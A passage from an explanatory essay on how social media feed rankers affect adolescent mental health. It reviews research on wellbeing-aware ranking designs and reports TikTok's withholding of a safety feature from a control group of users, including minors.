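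Allcott and colleagues' trials give a reason to doubt both sides' longitudinal evidence. The researchers checked two common observational methods against their experimental result, using the same participants. One method compares heavy users with light users, and the other compares each person with themselves over time. Both gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some suggested a benefit where the experiment had found harm, or the reverse. The participants were adults, but there is no obvious reason why the methods should work better for teenagers.

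Genes are another possible common cause, since some people may inherit tendencies both towards depression and towards spending a lot of time online. Selim Sametoğlu of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics has used data from nearly 7,000 people in a Dutch twin register to study whether mental health problems might lead to heavier social media use. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and usually grow up in the same home. If the twin who uses social media more is also more depressed, neither their genes nor their parents can easily explain the difference.

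Shorter intervals between surveys can also help, because an effect on mood might fade long before the next annual questionnaire. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* used 44,211 diary entries from 479 Dutch adolescents, or about 92 each over 100 days. With so many entries per person, the researchers could estimate how each participant's social media use was linked to their wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The links were consistently negative for 60% of the adolescents. For another 13.6%, social media use went with improvement on some outcomes and decline on others.

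The abstract describes these links as effects, but Tech Policy Press points out that a footnote calls the study descriptive. Selection could also produce diary entries with heavy use and low wellbeing on the same day.

The differences between platforms are more relevant to ranking. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram use was linked to worse mental health, though Instagram did slightly better than the other two. Snapchat and WhatsApp did better than all three. TikTok and YouTube mostly show videos that a ranker has chosen from strangers' accounts, while WhatsApp mainly carries messages from people the user knows. We would expect this pattern if ranked feeds were harmful, but also if talking to friends were good for teenagers and watching videos alone were not.

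## Rankers that take wellbeing into account

A platform that wants its ranker to serve users better can change what the score rewards. The three main ways are to add survey answers or quality ratings to the score, to rank by what people say they would ideally like to see, and to move risky items down for users whom software classifies as vulnerable. None of these designs has yet been shown to improve mental health. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the trials that hid toxic posts, which did measure wellbeing or symptoms, found no improvement either. Most of the evidence on the designs below concerns whether people come back to a platform, how they rate a single article, or how simulated users respond.

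### Survey answers and quality ratings

To use surveys in ranking, a company asks a small sample of users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Most users never answer, so engineers train a model to predict what each user would say about each post. The ranker then adds the prediction to the usual score:

score = engagement score + *w* × predicted survey answer + *u* × quality rating

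The quality rating might reflect the credibility of the source, or whether people who usually disagree with each other both like the post. The company chooses *w* and *u*, just as it chooses the weights for likes and comments.

The survey's effect on the ranking depends on *w*. In the earlier example with invented weights, the alarming news post scored 1.85 and the relative's photo 0.65. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time and a 30% chance for the news post. The photo moves ahead only if *w* is greater than 3, because its 0.4 lead on the survey, multiplied by *w*, must exceed the 1.2 difference in the original scores. A company that set *w* at 0.5 could truthfully tell the public that it ranks by user satisfaction, even though the order of these two posts would not change.

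*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews what companies have learned from such signals, drawing on a workshop with experts from industry and universities. It reports strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. But adding quality ratings and survey answers about individual posts can increase retention further, so a company can rank on more than engagement without losing users.

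A short test can miss this benefit. A misleading headline gets clicks right away, but some people who click may open the app less often over the following months. To see the later effect, a company has to keep some users on the old ranker for months and compare how often they return with how often users on the new ranker do.

Retention still differs from wellbeing, since a person can return every night to a feed that makes them miserable. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or wellbeing by enough for a typical company experiment to detect. This finding is consistent with the small effects in the randomised feed trials, but the effects on satisfaction and wellbeing could be either absent or too small for companies' tests to detect.

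The review also found that few people use a platform's ranking controls, but that the choices of those who do agree well with quality ratings and survey answers. A press of "Not interested" may therefore deserve more weight than its rarity suggests.

### Ranking by ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a ranker based on what people would ideally want to read. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained a separate model to predict each kind of rating from a person's responses to other posts.

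In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts. The software then recommended one of the ten remaining articles, choosing the one with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. They all then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had wanted it.

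The two models often recommended different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
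| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Amount they would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The click rate fell by 12 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. The drop across all users would be smaller, because the two models made the same recommendation for many people. If the three groups were equal in size, the recommendations differed for about 58% of participants, and the average drop would be about 7 points. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

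"Better off" here means a person's single answer about one article, and the researchers did not measure mood or symptoms. People enjoyed the ideal articles less, so this kind of ranker could plausibly leave someone more satisfied with their evening but in no better mood. In the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, ranking by what users said they wanted to see produced a happier selection of tweets, but those users rated tweets they had just read and were not asked about an ideal.

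The comparison also differs from a real feed in two ways. First, the "actual" model learned from what people said they wanted, while a commercial ranker learns from their behaviour. If people behave more impulsively than they say they do, the gap between an engagement-based ranker and an ideal-preference one would be wider than the table shows, both in benefits and in lost clicks. Second, the experiment ended after one article, and someone whose feed offered personal finance every evening might change their mind about what they would ideally read.

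### RankAid

The first two designs treat all users alike. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a ranker called RankAid that changes the feed only for people at risk of suicide. It takes the list from an ordinary recommender and rescores each item:

new score = max(0, *rel* − *α* × *v* × *ρ* + *β* × *v* × *τ*)

All the inputs run from 0 to 1. *rel* is the ordinary recommender's estimate that the user will like the item, and *v* is the user's vulnerability, where 1 means an extreme crisis. *ρ* is the item's risk and *τ* its power to calm or comfort. The weights *α* and *β* set how strongly the system penalises risk and rewards comfort, and the researchers started with 0.2 for both. When *v* is 0, the feed doesn't change.

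With equal weights, only the difference between comfort and risk matters, and no item can gain or lose more than 0.2. The table applies the rule to four invented videos.

| Video | *rel* | *ρ* | *τ* | Score at *v* = 0 | Score at *v* = 0.5 | Score at *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song about hopelessness | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Someone's recovery from depression | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
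| Crime report | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Cookery clip | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

For a user in crisis, the song loses 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for its risk and gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for its comfort, so it drops from first place to third. The cookery clip rises from last to second. For a user half as vulnerable, the recovery video already ranks above the song.

The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. No public dataset links viewing histories to clinical diagnoses, so they simulated the clinical data. They instructed a language model to act as a psychologist and rate each film's risk and comfort from its title, synopsis and tags. It gave *Toy Story* a risk of 0.05 and a comfort of 0.85, and the serial-killer thriller *Copycat* 0.70 and 0.30. It labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. The researchers then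 raised every user's simulated vulnerability from 0 to 1 and examined the top ten films in each list.

They measured accuracy with NDCG, a common score for ranked lists. It adds up the user's own ratings of the recommended films, dividing each by log₂(position + 1), so a film in third place counts half as much as it would in first. Dividing by the best possible total gives a perfect list a score of 1.

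| Simulated vulnerability | NDCG | Harmful films | Therapeutic films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0% | 97.0% |

Accuracy falls by 32%, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call the loss slight and acceptable. Most of the loss probably comes from the reward for comfort, because removing the harmful films means replacing only about one film in ten, while the share of therapeutic films rises by more than four in ten. The two weights are separate partly so that a platform that only wants to reduce risk can set *β* to zero, which would probably change the list much less.

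The test confirms that taking points away from films with a high risk label produces lists with fewer such films, which would happen whether or not the labels are right. The users were simulated, so none of them was in crisis and their mood and symptoms could not change. They also did not react to their new lists. This matters because Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which fixed penalties on problematic content can fail, or increase harm in the long run, once users' tastes shift in response. RankAid's penalties vary with the user's state, which might avoid the problem, but the simulation did not test this.

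### Rewarding an improvement in mood

RankAid scores each item separately and never learns whether its choices helped. Reinforcement learning could in principle do better, because the software tries different choices and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, describe such a system. An ordinary engagement model picks the videos until a user has spent three days in a row in a negative or neutral state, and then the learning system takes over. Its reward is:

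reward = engagement + *α* × emotional recovery + *β* × improvement in linked behaviour

The engagement part includes watch time and scrolling. The recovery part gives a fixed bonus whenever the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The last part rewards changes in behaviour that a separate analysis identified as causes of the next day's emotion.

Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and 1,000 videos over 30 days, with no real users. Compared with the engagement model alone, the full system cut the average number of days in a negative state from 5.22 to 2.14 and reduced the engagement reward by only 2.25%.

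The simulation's definition of emotion undermines this result. It infers emotions from behaviour, so steady viewing with many interactions counts as "happy", passive use as "disappointed", and much scrolling with little watching as "stressed". A user who starts watching more can therefore "recover" without feeling any better. The system would reward engagement as if it were satisfaction, which is the mistake it is meant to correct. The emotion classifier's accuracy of 98.3% has the same weakness, since it measures agreement with labels derived from behaviour.

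The emotional part of the reward also made little difference. When the researchers switched it off, negative days rose from 14.98 to 15.45, about half a day in a month, and recovery time fell slightly, from 7.82 days to 7.74. Switching off the engagement part changed only one of the four published figures, the average valence of users' emotions, which fell from −0.006 to −0.029. The researchers do not explain why the full system has 14.98 negative days in this comparison and 2.14 in the other.

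A deployed version would need a better measure of emotion, such as short mood questions in the feed. It would also have to experiment on people in a low mood, because reinforcement learning works partly by trying recommendations that turn out not to help.

### When the software misjudges a user

Both systems depend on identifying vulnerable users, which RankAid leaves to other software. Even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more people without depression than with it, and it will miss some who are depressed. Someone wrongly flagged might find a drama they were following replaced by light comedy, while someone who has stopped posting might get no protection. RankAid's sliding scale reduces the effect of these errors a little, because a user with a vulnerability of 0.2 sees no item move by more than 0.04.

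Mistakes about content could do more harm, because they affect the people the system is meant to help. Suppose the labelling software detects a mention of self-harm in the recovery video and gives the video a risk of 0.8 and a comfort of 0.3. At full vulnerability, the video's score falls to 0.45, below the song about hopelessness, and the user misses the one video made by somebody who has been through the same thing. The software could also easily make the opposite mistake, since a post with a recovery hashtag can contain something that might reinforce the illness.

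People in recovery are especially hard to classify. They may write about their illness more openly than they did when they were most unwell, and follow others who do the same. Software that treats this as a sign of crisis would hide the accounts that support them, possibly for as long as they keep talking about it. The same viewing history could also come from someone who finds such posts comforting or someone who wants to stop seeing them.

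The platform would also have to keep an up-to-date estimate of each user's suicide risk. Staff could misuse this record, hackers could steal it, and a court could order the company to hand it over. The feed itself could also reveal the estimate to friends who knew what a sudden run of comedies and relaxing videos meant. Platforms could reduce these risks by deleting the estimate after each session, or by letting users decide when to turn the protection on. The second option needs no inference about anyone's health, but people in a crisis may not think to use it.

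Another way to avoid the problem is to limit repetition. A ranker that never shows anyone more than a few sad videos in a row does not have to identify who is depressed. TikTok built a similar safeguard, and a test of it became the subject of a political dispute in August 2026.

### The safety feature TikTok withheld

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects that might be harmful if watched too much, such as loneliness and extreme dieting. By early 2022 it had given the new version to 90% of its American users. The other 10%, about 15 million people, kept the old one, as Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (2026). The company chose this 10% at random and did not exclude minors.

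The report draws on a confidential 14-page document that TikTok employees wrote in March 2023, after the magazine had asked about teenagers' safety. The employees had reviewed the account of a 16-year-old in the control group who died by suicide in February 2022. Of the 7,563 videos TikTok had sent to the account in two weeks, almost 10% broke the platform's rules, and another 73% did not break them but had themes such as sadness, break-ups and mental health struggles. According to the document, TikTok's safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design", and the decision about the test had balanced safety against the ability to measure daily active users and other core metrics.

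The document shows that the safeguard was off and what the account received, but it can't show whether the safeguard would have stopped the videos or what part they played in the boy's death. He had also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, which the employees thought had probably prompted some of the recommendations. His searches are consistent with selection, but they don't rule out harm from what he was then shown.

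On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent TikTok's executives 13 questions to answer by 1 September (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators asked who had approved the test, why it included minors, and whether the company had assessed the risks beforehand. They also requested the full document, a list of every American test since 2019 that had withheld a protection, and the results of this test, including any differences between the groups.

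TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). It had earlier told Bloomberg Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. The magazine published the document itself in early September, the Greek news site Cretalive (2026) reported.

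New York's attorney general then added the test to an existing lawsuit, arguing that TikTok had made the app less safe for the control group by design. Carville and Mekelburg's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a filing that some users in its tests keep the original experience, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The lawsuit also alleges "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of young people, some of whom had tried to turn on a safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026).

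The senators used their letter to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate's version would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors' mental health, including anxiety and depression. In June, the House of Representatives passed a related bill that left out that requirement because of concerns about free speech.

A company needs a comparison group to find out whether a safeguard works, so the objection to this test is mainly about its size, length, purpose and participants. A former member of TikTok's safety staff told Bloomberg Businessweek that the control group was much too large and that the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content. Sample-size calculations support his criticism of the group's size, since a simple comparison needs only about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD in PHQ-8 scores.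 Detecting differences in rarer outcomes, such as self-harm, would require many more people, but TikTok's stated concern was with daily users and other core metrics.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the test ran for up to a year. The employees who wrote the document recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for only seven days. That would expose people to much less risk but make the test useless for measuring symptoms, because the PHQ-8 asks about the past two weeks. A company that wanted to know whether the safeguard reduces depression could instead ask adult volunteers to join a test of a couple of months and give them the questionnaire throughout. If anyone's score rose sharply, the company could return them to the safer feed.
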